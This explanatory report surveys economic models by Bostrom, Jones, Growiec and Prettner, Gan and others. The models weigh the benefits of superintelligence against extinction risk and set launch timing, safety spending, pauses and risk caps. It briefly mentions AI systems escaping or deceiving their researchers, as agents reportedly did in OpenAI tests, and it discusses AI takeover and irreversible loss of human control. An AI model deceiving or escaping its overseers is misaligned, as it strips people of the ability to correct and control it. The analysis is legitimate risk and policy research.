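Bostrom assumes that without superintelligence people have an average of 40 years left, roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. With superintelligence, he assumes everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the quality of life stays the same, the break-even risk of catastrophe is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing proves too hard to cure, the break-even risk is 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. The break-even risk is higher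 if life also gets better.

| Remaining life after a successful launch | Same quality | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

If the risk is small, far smaller benefits than these would justify a launch. At a 1% risk, a launch breaks even if it lengthens the average remaining life from 40 years to 40.4, a gain of about five months. At 10%, the gain has to be almost four and a half years. For someone who counts only people now alive, a 1% risk therefore cannot justify a permanent ban unless superintelligence would do very little for health.

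The formula compares launching immediately with never launching, so it counts against a permanent halt but doesn't apply to a ten-year one. Bostrom finds that some delay is often worthwhile. The formula also accounts only for death. He suggests that people could tolerate an even higher chance of superintelligence having the wrong goals, because it might not kill everyone. Anyone who would hate to live permanently under an AI's control should set the threshold lower.

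### How firm the threshold is

The 97% figure assumes that a successful launch is certain to bring 1,400-year lives. If there is only a 10% chance of that, and life otherwise stays as it is, the threshold falls to 77%. On this reasoning, even someone who sees only a 1% chance of such long lives should accept a 25% risk of everybody dying. The reward is so large that it outweighs strong doubts about it, much as in Pascal's mugging, although a 1% chance is far higher than the chance that the mugger will keep his promise. The modest case is a safer guide because it relies on a benefit that medicine might plausibly deliver.

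Discounting lowers both thresholds. If people value each year of life 3% less than the year before, as Bostrom does in one version of his model, the 1,400-year threshold falls from 97% to 44% and the 60-year threshold from 33% to about 15%.

The threshold also depends on how much ordinary medicine would extend life. Suppose research without superintelligence would raise the average remaining life from 40 years to 50. In the modest case, superintelligence then adds only ten years, and the threshold is 17%. With the 3% discount as well, it is about 7%. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and accepts these assumptions should oppose the launch even if they care only about people now alive.

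People also dislike gambling with their lives. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin toss that doubles their remaining life on heads and kills them on tails, though the basic formula treats the gain and the loss as equal. He therefore assumes that additional years become gradually less valuable, at a rate taken from health economics research. But with that rate and no discounting, a person should still accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death for a doubled lifespan. Most people would probably refuse that too, so his correction seems too small.

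An average threshold also hides conflicts between people. In the modest case, where everyone gains 20 years, a person with five years left should accept a risk of up to 80%, while a child with 70 years left should accept only 22%. Bostrom agrees that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch than the healthy and comfortable. He adds that a society that gives priority to the worst off should move faster. But a government that launched at a 50% risk for the sake of the dying would be risking the lives of children, who have decades to lose.

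### When the benefit is wealth

Bostrom's thresholds depend mainly on longer lives. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Stanford economist Charles Jones asks what risk people should accept in return for economic growth. In his basic model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate g, but each year of using it carries a chance δ of extinction. Society chooses how many years, T, to use AI.

After T years, the chance of having survived is e^(−δT), and consumption has grown from c0 to c = c0·e^(gT). If u(c) is the value people get from a year at that level of consumption, the aim is to make e^(−δT) × u(c) as large as possible. One more year of AI adds value through growth, equal to g·c·u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of a little extra consumption. It also brings an expected loss of δ·u(c). People should stop when the two are equal, which gives the condition

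u(c)/(u′(c)·c) = g/δ

*Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, a slide deck by Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, explains the condition in terms of money. The left side is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For an American today it is about 6, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000. If AI raises growth to 10% a year and the risk is 1% a year, the right side is 10. Society should then use AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their annual consumption.

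How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, θ. When θ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's well-being. When θ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when θ is 3, a quarter as much. The table gives the solutions to Jones's condition for these three values, using 10% growth, a 1% annual risk and a starting value of 6.

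| θ | Years of using AI | Consumption compared with today | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2.4% |

Changing θ from 1 to 2 reduces the acceptable risk from one in three to less than one in twenty. If the risk is above about 1.7% a year, the best choice in the model is never to start, for any of these three values of θ. This is because the first year's growth brings less benefit than the expected loss from that year's risk, and the balance gets worse as people grow richer.

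These results depend on the model's assumption that people can stop using AI, keep their new wealth and end the danger at once. If a superintelligence could not be switched off, society would face a single decision, and the most relevant figure would be the risk worth taking once for a permanent rise in wealth. When θ is 2, today's consumption has a value of 6 in this model and infinite consumption has a value of only 7, so nobody should accept more than a one-in-seven risk of extinction, about 14%, for any amount of wealth. When θ is 3, the limit is about 8%. When θ is 1, there is no limit, because enough wealth could make up for any risk short of certain death.

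The acceptable risk is higher if AI would lengthen people's lives. If it doubled their lifespans and left their consumption unchanged, they should accept a one-off risk of up to 50%, far more than they should accept for infinite wealth when θ is 2. Jones found that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality, a result he calls surprising. A rich person gains little from more consumption but can still enjoy another year of life. This is also why Bostrom's thresholds are so high. The decision to go ahead should therefore depend much more on how much AI would do for medicine than on forecasts of economic growth.

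### A planner who would rather go without

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much more cautious conclusion. They imagine a benevolent planner acting for humanity and facing AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people. They expect the AI to take over the important decisions, because firms and governments that kept people in charge would lose to competitors that did not. If the AI's goals match human flourishing, the economy grows enormously; otherwise, humanity may die out, either immediately or after the danger has built up unnoticed.

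The planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a low probability of extinction. If nothing can reduce it to zero, the planner may prefer to do without such AI. Growiec and Prettner find that the only change that overturns this baseline result is allowing the value of consumption to rise without limit.

A person whose θ is 2 should accept a permanent cut of about 6% in consumption to remove a 1% risk of extinction, and a cut of about 11% to remove a 2% risk. The same person would not accept a 15% risk even in exchange for infinite wealth.

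Growiec and Prettner therefore disagree with Jones less than it seems. His model also supports caution when θ is 2 or more and AI brings only wealth. The papers differ in that Jones lets society use AI for a few years and then stop, while Growiec and Prettner expect a takeover to be irreversible. They also count the loss of everything humanity could later have enjoyed, whereas Bostrom counts only the remaining years of people now alive. They weigh extinction against faster growth, so their results do not settle what risk would be worth taking for much longer lives.

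Researchers disagree about which value of θ is realistic. Growiec and Prettner regard their level of risk aversion as realistic, and Jones uses 2 in his later work. But Lashkari cites studies of how the value people place on their lives rises with income, which imply a θ of only about 0.3 to 0.8. With values that low, Jones's first model leads to the absurd recommendation that society should never stop using AI, even though extinction becomes almost certain, because the tiny chance of surviving comes with ever greater wealth. This is a form of the fanaticism that Beckstead and Thomas examine. The studies Lashkari cites measure how people behave at today's incomes, and they are a poor guide to how people would value a thousand times as much.

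### What a life is worth to a government

Deciding how much to spend on safety is a separate calculation, and it requires a way to compare lives with money. Governments use the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from the trades people make between money and small risks. Suppose workers will take a job with an additional one-in-10,000 chance of death each year if it pays $1,000 more a year. Among 10,000 such workers, one more will die each year on average, and together they will receive an extra $10 million, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure measures how much money people will give up to reduce a small risk, not the price at which any of them would agree to die.

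US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million or more. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses that figure to estimate how much society should spend to reduce the danger from AI, assuming that companies will develop it. If the risk of death is 1%, removing it is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 a person. This is more than the annual output of the US economy per person, about $85,000. If the catastrophe would come within ten or twenty years, society could justify spending roughly 5% to 10% of its income each year to remove the whole risk.

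Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic. The disease threatened to kill about 0.3% of people, and the United States gave up nearly 4% of its output, mostly because people stayed at home to avoid infection. He admits nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. Lashkari adds that Covid deaths and the cost of preventing them were much clearer than anything about AI. The comparison shows that people will make large sacrifices to avoid a risk below 1%, at least when they can see others dying of it.

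### How much spending the risk justifies

Removing the whole risk may be impossible, so Jones builds a model in which spending removes part of it. His baseline has a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade, half of which spending cannot remove. Spending a full year's output would remove half of the rest. Under these assumptions, optimal spending is 15.8% of output every year for ten years. If the risk is 0.5%, it is 8.3%.

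Jones also runs the model many times, varying the risk from zero to 2%, the share of that risk that spending can remove from none to all, and the effect of spending a year's output from nothing to almost complete success. The recommended spending averages more than 8% of output and is at least 1% in most cases. These figures exclude concern for future generations, which would raise them.

How much to spend depends heavily on how well spending reduces the risk. Solving Jones's equation with a fifth of the risk removable, instead of half, lowers the recommended spending from 15.8% to about 5.9%. It falls to zero if less than about 12% of the risk is removable. Jones says the cases with no spending are essentially those where the risk is low and the methods for reducing it are poor.

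However, the percentages seem too high by Jones's own reasoning, at least in the March 2025 version of the paper. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs each person about 1.6 years of income. In his model, this lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to about 0.67%. At the value he gives to people's remaining lives, that reduction is worth about 0.4 years of income, a quarter of its cost. The discrepancy appears to arise because Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption but measures spending as a share of income over the whole ten-year period. If both use the ten-year period, his baseline justifies no spending, and the model recommends 15.8% when the risk is 10%.

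His simpler calculation doesn't have this problem and provides a test that doesn't require a model. One per cent of US output is about $850 a person each year, or $8,500 over ten years. At $10 million a life, that is worth spending if it lowers everyone's risk of death by at least 0.085 percentage points, which is about a twelfth of a 1% risk or less than a hundredth of a 10% risk.

It is uncertain whether real safety work would pass that test. In Jones's baseline, spending 1% of output for ten years removes only about 3% of the risk. But Jones measures effectiveness by what spending a whole year's output would achieve, and the first few billion dollars could achieve much more per dollar if researchers start with the cheapest and most promising work. A small programme can therefore be worth funding even when the optimal spending in the model is zero.

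### The case without future generations

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments should use this kind of calculation for catastrophes in general. They start by objecting to a familiar argument for preventing extinction, which appeals to the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Following that argument would require governments to impose extreme sacrifices on people alive today for minuscule reductions in risk. Voters would not accept this, they argue, so a democratic government cannot base its policy on the argument.

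They show that the risk to people now alive is large enough without it. They use Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one. Spread evenly, that is about 1.85% a decade. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion of the world's nine billion people, so an average American's chance of dying in one over the next decade is at least five-ninths of 1.85%. After allowing for people who die of other causes first, they estimate that chance at about 1%, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

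At $10 million a life, lowering the risk of death by a tenth of a percentage point for each of about 340 million Americans would be worth $3.4 trillion, because it would prevent 340,000 expected deaths. Shulman and Thornley can point to specific measures against pandemics, such as better protective equipment and prototype vaccines for the families of viruses most likely to cause an outbreak. They acknowledge that their estimates for AI are the most speculative of the three, and that the danger from AI may be concentrated in later decades, which would reduce the risk in this one.

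In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one based on strong concern for the distant future. This supports the claim that a small risk justifies substantial effort, which matters to the argument for speeding up safety work while development continues at the same pace.

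### If spending does not lower the risk

Cost-benefit analysis only partly supports the view that safety work should keep pace with capabilities. Under it, a government should spend on safety until another dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth, and that point is not tied to how fast capabilities advance. Safety work should advance faster than capabilities if it is cheap and effective, but a government should spend little on it if it hardly lowers the risk, even when capabilities are advancing quickly.

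A recommendation to spend little on safety can leave a serious risk in place. Suppose that the risk is 10% and that no affordable safety work would reduce it. The best amount to spend is then close to nothing, and the 10% risk remains. Whether to accept that risk or halt development depends on the benefits of AI. Jones's spending model does not address this choice, because he assumes that AI will go ahead.

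In Bostrom's modest case, where superintelligence adds 20 years to the average life, a 10% risk is acceptable to people now alive. If the only benefit is wealth and θ is 2, the same 10% risk is acceptable if consumption at least triples permanently. If θ is 3, no amount of wealth makes it acceptable. Going ahead is much easier to defend at a 1% risk, because when θ is 2, a permanent rise of about 6% in consumption would compensate for it.

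Supporters of continuing at the same pace can therefore be wrong about one of their premises and still keep their conclusion. If the risk is 1%, people alive today could gain from going ahead even if safety spending fails, although safety work would no longer be the justification. If the risk is nearer 10%, supporters need either effective safety work or good evidence that superintelligence would lengthen people's lives.

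Lashkari argues that the two decisions are hard to treat separately because most of the measures AI researchers propose for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. A rule that a company must test a model thoroughly before using it to build the next one counts as safety work, but it also slows progress. Safety work can therefore delay AI's benefits, and safety budgets don't include that loss. When a government compares safety work with a halt, it should count the delayed benefits against both.

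### Should only existing people count?

Bostrom's paper angered some readers who had learned from him to worry about extinction. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls support for accelerating AI in present circumstances abhorrent. He is especially troubled that Bostrom considers only people alive today, because Bostrom's earlier work did much to make philosophers care about the distant future. Häggström says he cares about future generations and the analysis leaves this preference out.

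Häggström also objects that Bostrom measures people's well-being instead of asking what they want. He expects that if you asked an average person what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000, they would think the question was mad rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He has no survey to support this, but Bostrom's remark about the coin toss suggests that Häggström is at least partly right. Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, which a later section discusses.

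His last complaint is that Bostrom can defend the paper by saying he only worked out what one moral view implies, while its readers come away thinking that they should hurry. This is a motte-and-bailey, in which someone promotes a bold claim but retreats to a modest one when challenged. The complaint is partly fair. Bostrom's subtitle limits the paper to "existing people", and he says that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. But his conclusion states without any such condition that superintelligence should be compared to surgery and not to Russian roulette, which someone who cares about future generations has no reason to accept.

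Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a similar objection in a comment on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Kulveit argued that besides long and pleasant lives, ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. Kulveit thinks the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's wishes and lets a planner decide when to operate.

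Bostrom replied that he does not claim the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible and complicated view, like one theory in a "moral parliament" where several moral theories each have some votes. He argues that if ethics is complicated, it makes sense to study one part at a time. In the surgery case, he says, the patient still makes the decision, but it helps if somebody has first worked out the risks and benefits. He also thinks that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake while grandchildren may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake.

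This is a good defence of writing the paper, but a weaker one of using its thresholds to make policy. Concern for relatives may cancel out among people already alive, but the wish for humanity to continue after one's death does not, because nobody has an opposite wish of similar strength. A person-affecting view could count that wish, since the people who have it exist now. That would lower the thresholds, even though the view would still give no weight to future people for their own sake.

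The person-affecting view has some appeal. A couple who decide not to have a child have not harmed the child, because there is no child to harm. It also seems wrong to let a sick person die so that a larger number of people can come into existence later. But a strict version has implications most people would reject. If everyone became infertile but otherwise lived out their lives happily, humanity would end, yet nothing would be wrong under a strict version that counts only well-being. Another commenter on Bostrom's post pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a remote hope of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago if they had.

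People can also give future generations some weight without letting them outweigh everyone alive. A simple extension of Bostrom's formula shows how much this lowers the threshold. Suppose that humanity would continue for F more years at its present size, with or without superintelligence, and that each of those years counts as much as a year of life now. In the modest case, a launch gains 20 years for each living person and risks losing the 60 years that person would then have, plus F. The threshold becomes 20/(60 + F), which is 33% when F is zero, 10% when F is 140 years, and 1% when F is about 1,900 years.

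In the 1,400-year case the threshold is 1,360/(1,400 + F), which falls to 1% with about 135,000 years of future history. Someone who values future years at a tenth of present ones would need ten times as many. Neither figure is outlandish for a species that has already existed for some 300,000 years. Two people can agree that the risk is 1% and that superintelligence would add decades to our lives, and still disagree about launching it because one of them cares about the next few thousand years.

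Counting future people does not automatically favour a permanent ban. The calculation assumes that humanity would last equally long without superintelligence. If superintelligence could protect us from pandemics and wars, or make a much larger and better future possible, never building it would also deprive future generations of a great deal. In earlier work on the impersonal view, Bostrom concluded that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction. People who care about the distant future therefore have a reason to wait for as long as waiting makes the launch safer.

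## When waiting is worth what it costs

Without a permanent ban, developers must still decide when to launch superintelligence. Waiting makes the launch safer if safety research reduces the danger every year, but people who die in the meantime get none of the benefits. Someone who would rather accept a 20% risk than never have superintelligence should still wait a year if that would cut the risk to 10%. The best launch date therefore depends on how much each year of delay reduces the risk.

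### A rule for when to launch

Bostrom's simplest timing model uses the same two death rates as his comparison of launching now with never launching. The rate is 2.5% a year without superintelligence (m0) and about 0.07% a year after a successful launch (m1). Safety work cuts P, the probability that a launch kills everyone, by the same fraction each year. If that fraction is 10%, P falls at a continuous rate λ of −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

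Suppose society waits a little longer. The gains and losses can all be measured per year, as shares of the value of a successful launch. Safety work lowers the risk by λP. People also live through the waiting time, and a year of ordinary life is worth 1/1,400 of the 1,400-year life they hope for, which equals m1. But a share m0 of them die, and each of those loses a 1 − P chance of the long life. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the gains only just match the loss:

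λP + m1 = m0(1 − P)

Solving for P gives the level of risk at which to launch:

P* = (m0 − m1)/(λ + m0)

If the risk falls by 10% a year, P* is 0.0243/0.130, or about 18.6%. A risk that starts at 20% takes 8.1 months to fall to that level, which matches Bostrom's table. If the risk starts below 18.6%, the best choice in the model is to launch at once.

| Share of the risk that safety work removes each year | Initial risk 1% | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
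|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | Launch now | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 1.7 months | 5.9 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months |

Slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch, because waiting achieves little if progress is slow and the safety work is soon finished if progress is very fast. The longest delays are justified when the rate of progress is between these extremes and the initial risk is high.

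A 1% risk almost never justifies waiting in this model. P* falls below 1% only if λ exceeds about 2.4, which means that safety work must remove more than 91% of the risk every year. Someone who accepts the model and thinks the risk is this small should therefore oppose even a short pause, unless they expect safety work to reduce the risk that quickly.

### The death rate behind the rule

That conclusion depends heavily on the 2.5% death rate. Bostrom treats that rate as constant, but real death rates are low for most of life and high at the end. The 170,000 daily deaths he cites come to 62 million a year, or roughly 0.76% of a world population of 8.2 billion. The model's rate is about three times as high.

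For a short delay, the current death rate, 0.76% a year, is the right one to use, because the harm of waiting is the deaths that occur in the meantime. The following calculations use Bostrom's formula but are not his. If safety work still cuts the risk by 10% a year, using 0.76% lowers P* from 18.6% to about 6%. A 20% risk then justifies a delay of about 11 years instead of 8 months. The true delay would be somewhat shorter, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. For a 1% risk, waiting becomes worthwhile if safety work removes about half of the risk each year, rather than 91%.

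The size of the benefit matters too. If the death rate stays at 2.5% but a successful launch gives people 60 more years instead of 1,400, P* is about 6.4%, and a 20% risk justifies a delay of nearly 11 years. Long delays can therefore make sense for people who care only about those now alive, if either the death rate or the benefit from superintelligence is lower than the model assumes.

### Discounting, better lives and tests

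Bostrom then makes the model more realistic, and some of the changes lengthen the best delay while others shorten it. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, a 3% yearly discount lengthens the best delay from 8.1 months to 2.6 years, because the distant centuries of a long life count for little. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, waiting means missing something better, and the best choice is to launch at once. Adding the risk aversion he takes from health economics makes the best delay 1.1 years.

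Even with all of these adjustments, the model can justify an extremely dangerous launch. If the initial risk is 50%, society should wait 8.4 years and then launch at a risk of 20.6%, because in the model another year of waiting would do more harm than good. Few governments could defend a one-in-five chance of killing everyone on those grounds, and many people would take the result as a reason to reject the model's way of valuing lives.

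While waiting, society might also learn how dangerous a system is. In another version of the model, nobody knows the initial risk, which could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20%. A system's chance of failing each test equals its current risk, so a system with a 10% risk passes nine times out of ten and one with a 20% risk passes eight times out of ten. Such tests can expose a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

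Even weak tests improve the decision. In one scenario they lengthen the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another they shorten the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the risk slightly, because society stops delaying systems that keep passing. This is a reason to end a halt when a stated condition is met rather than on a fixed date, assuming the people in charge would hold back a system that failed.

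### Why a late pause might be worth more

The assumption so far has been that a year of safety research removes the same share of the risk whenever it is done. Bostrom doubts this. Before the first system capable of superintelligence exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can examine the system itself, raise its capabilities gradually and use it to help with their research. He expects a burst of progress at that stage, followed by diminishing returns.

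In his scenarios, safety work removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after such a system becomes available and 25% a year for the next year. The rate then drops to 5% or 10% for five years, and to 2% after that. Work in the first 1.3 years therefore removes almost half of the risk. At the 5% rate, work over the next five years removes less than a quarter of what is left.

The resulting pauses are short. If the system were available today, a 5% risk would justify a pause of 3.6 months, and a 20% risk one of 1.3 years. These lengths are simply the points at which Bostrom assumes progress slows down. When he also lets society choose how fast to reach the first such system, it often does best to hurry there and then pause, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". With a 20% initial risk and five years to go at the normal speed, the best plan in one scenario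 is to get there immediately and launch 1.3 years later.

The advice conflicts with calls to slow down now. It also conflicts with the same-pace position, because it requires a deliberate stop when the commercial pressure to launch would be greatest. His table gives no pause for a 1% risk, but this also changes at the lower death rate of 0.76% a year. Assuming no discounting and no improvement in quality of life, even a 1% risk would then justify waiting through the first 3.6 months.

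The case for hurrying is much weaker than the case for pausing late. Bostrom gives good reasons to expect researchers to learn more from the real system, but he chose the rates himself, and there is no evidence that the first months would remove 30% of the risk. In his models, all of the danger from AI also comes at launch. But a system that researchers are still studying could escape or deceive them, as agents in OpenAI's tests showed on a small scale. If that is a serious possibility, reaching such a system sooner is itself dangerous.

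Changes in death rates during the wait could also shift the best date. Bostrom thinks systems just short of superintelligence are more likely to raise death rates than to lower them, for instance by helping people make biological weapons. Higher death rates would favour a shorter pause. But a breakthrough against ageing would greatly reduce the harm of waiting. If people were confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, they could expect fewer deaths from a 50-year delay than from a ten-year delay at present.

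### If future generations count

On the impersonal view, the deaths of individuals hardly affect the timing, because what matters is whether humanity gets a long future at all. If that future would last a billion years and a delay only shortens it, one percentage point of extra safety is worth 1% of it and would justify a delay of ten million years. Bostrom made this argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) and put the figure at over ten million years.

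Nobody proposes waiting that long, because humanity could die out from other causes first. Damon Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) includes this danger when working out the best time to launch artificial general intelligence (AGI). By Bostrom's summary, that time is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard from those other causes. A hazard, or hazard rate, is the chance per year or month that a harm occurs, given that it hasn't happened yet.

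The condition follows from the chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch. After a wait of t years, this chance is e^(−bt) × (1 − P), where b is the yearly chance of extinction from causes other than AI and 1 − P is the probability of a safe launch. Waiting raises the chance of survival as long as 1 − P grows by a proportion greater than b each year. If P falls at the rate λ, society should launch when P reaches b/(λ + b). This is the person-affecting rule with b in place of the death rate and without the small allowance for m1.

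The table applies both rules to safety work that removes 10% of the risk each year. The background hazards are illustrative, and all figures except those in the first row are additional calculations.

| What a year of waiting costs | Launch when the risk falls to | Delay if the risk starts at 1% | Delay if the risk starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of people die | 18.6% | None | 8 months |
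| 0.76% of people die | 6% | None | About 11 years |
| 0.1% chance of extinction from other causes | 0.9% | 7 months | 29 years |
| 0.01% chance of extinction from other causes | 0.09% | 22 years | 51 years |

At a 1% risk, the best choice therefore ranges from launching today to waiting 22 years. Even on the impersonal view, the wait should end once other dangers make further delay riskier than launching. That point comes sooner if new biological or military technologies add to those dangers.

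### Danger from time and danger from progress

Waiting can also increase the danger from AI itself. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risk, which builds up with time spent in a dangerous condition, from step risk, which comes with each advance to a more capable system. *Existential Risk and Growth* (2026), an economics working paper by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, similarly separates risk that builds up with time from risk that builds up with progress.

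Suppose each month of running a system carries a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, and building its successor carries a one-off chance of 2%. If the successor arrives after six months, the total risk is about 5%. If a slowdown delays the successor to 12 months, the total is about 8%. The slowdown doubles the state risk from 3% to 6% but leaves the step risk at 2%, because society still builds the same successor.

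Slowing down therefore reduces the danger only if something useful happens in the extra time. Safety research can make both the current system and its successor less dangerous. Moving from one to the other carefully might also be safer than rushing, although the simple accounting does not include this.

The level of AI capability at which society slows down or stops also matters. Halting when AI systems are still fairly harmless avoids all the later steps and adds little state risk, while advancing slowly through very dangerous levels adds a great deal. For this reason, someone could support a halt at today's level and still prefer a quick transition to a slow one if the transition is going to happen.

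### A cap on danger and a limit on delay

Rules for pacing AI have to limit both the danger and the delay. The AI Futures Project has suggested that outside assessors estimate the existential risk each leading company poses and that the government cap it, for example at 1% a month. But a country that slows down too much could lose its lead to a rival. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines whether a regulator can promise to cap both the monthly risk and the delay.

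Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a laboratory that divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. The model starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability research speeds up as the systems improve. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both the state risk and the step risk of every later system.

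The main inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements. At full speed, the transition takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control. Capping the risk lowers that chance to about 40%. There are three leading companies, and the leading country has room to delay by about a year.

Gan treats the fall from 75% to 40% as the effect of a 12-month pause and works backwards to calculate that each month of safety research at its usual level must remove 8.3% of all later danger. Gan therefore assumes from the start that extra time for safety research works well. The model's results show what follows from that assumption but are not evidence for it.

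His cap on the total hazard is about 4.9% a month, or 1.6% for each of the three companies. Without safety research, the state risk of the final system would be about 57 times that, so safety research would have to halve it almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all the laboratory's computing power, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, the 18 that development takes at full speed plus the 12 months of permitted delay.

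If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, the work takes more than 30 months, and no rule can satisfy both promises. The regulator has to write the rules before anyone knows the true figure.

Gan also describes a plan that keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. The laboratory spends 12 months using all its computing power for safety research, then repeats the 18 months of development at the original speed. Because its computing power doubles every six months, it has four times as much after the first year. Capability research then needs only an eighth of it instead of half, which leaves the rest for safety research.

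| Productivity of safety research, compared with the assumed level | Can a regulator promise both? | Loss of services to customers over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Below 57% | No | Not applicable |
| 57% to 69% | Unknown | Unknown |
| 69% | Yes, with the 12-month plan | 13% |
| 100% | Yes, with 7.5 months of safety research first | 4.1% |

At 69% productivity, the 12-month plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. This slightly understates the plan's benefit, because the 75% figure assumes the higher productivity. The loss over five years is only 13% because services are much more valuable in the later years, but customers would still get nothing for 30 months. If development takes 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the loss rises to 43%. Gan doesn't count the people who would die while waiting for better medicine, or put a monetary value on the lower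 risk.

A monthly cap is also a looser limit than it seems. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be about 60%. The plan's total risk is much lower because its hazard stays well below the cap most of the time.

Someone who thinks the risk is small would find the 1% cap easy to accept. Gan notes that a lower starting risk scales down the hazard in his model. If the total risk at full speed were 1% instead of 75%, the highest monthly hazard would be about 0.3% for each company, so the cap would never slow anyone down. It would require a slowdown only if the total risk reached about 3.4%. These figures are this report's calculations, not Gan's, and assume that the danger rises with capability as it does in his scenario. On that assumption, both sides could accept the cap in advance without agreeing on the probability of catastrophe,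 but only if assessors could measure the hazard, which nobody can do at present.

### Early pauses, late pauses and unused computing power

In Gan's scenario, an early pause lowers the risk and a late one raises it. Three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three of the 18 months, when the systems are most capable. At the start, pausing is fairly safe, and everything researchers learn reduces the danger still to come. Near the end, a pause leaves the laboratory running a very dangerous system, and what researchers learn can reduce only the little danger still ahead. If safety research continues at its usual level, a pause stops being worthwhile after month 15.9.

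A 12-month pause at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15% if the computing power used for capability research moves to safety research and development then resumes at its original pace. Gan finds no better starting date, even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. A later start is clearly better only if, in addition, half of what researchers learn early no longer applies to the final systems. The best time to start is then month 9.2, which leaves a 27% risk instead of 30%.

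Gan's early pause would still come after considerable further progress, because month zero in his model is when AI already automates software engineering. It may therefore conflict less with Bostrom's preference for a late pause than it seems to. Gan doesn't compare it with a pause today. The two also disagree about the danger of development itself, which Bostrom's models leave out. If dangerous behaviour appears well before launch, Gan's timing is safer.

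A pause can affect the risk even if safety research achieves nothing. Unused computing power builds up during the pause as chips and data centres accumulate, which people call an overhang, so a laboratory that resumes without limits can move faster than before. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start delays the end of the transition by only 5.2 months, because the laboratory restarts with four times as much computing power.

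In the model, the faster catch-up reduces the state risk because the laboratory spends less time at each dangerous level of capability. An early 12-month pause therefore lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if researchers learn nothing from it. The same pause started after month 12.8 raises the chance of catastrophe, because a year spent with a dangerous system adds more risk than the faster catch-up removes.

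The benefit may not be real, because it assumes that step risk is the same whether a laboratory advances quickly or slowly. Gan acknowledges, citing Trammell and Aschenbrenner, that the catch-up could increase the total risk if rapid advances are more dangerous than gradual ones. That seems more plausible than his assumption, because rapid progress would leave less time to notice warning signs. The AI Futures Project warns that computing power left unused under an international agreement could lead to very fast progress once the agreement ends. Bostrom adds that society would have had less experience of living with weaker systems. In an extreme case, he says, a pause might last until people could run a dangerous system on consumer hardware, when nobody could control it.

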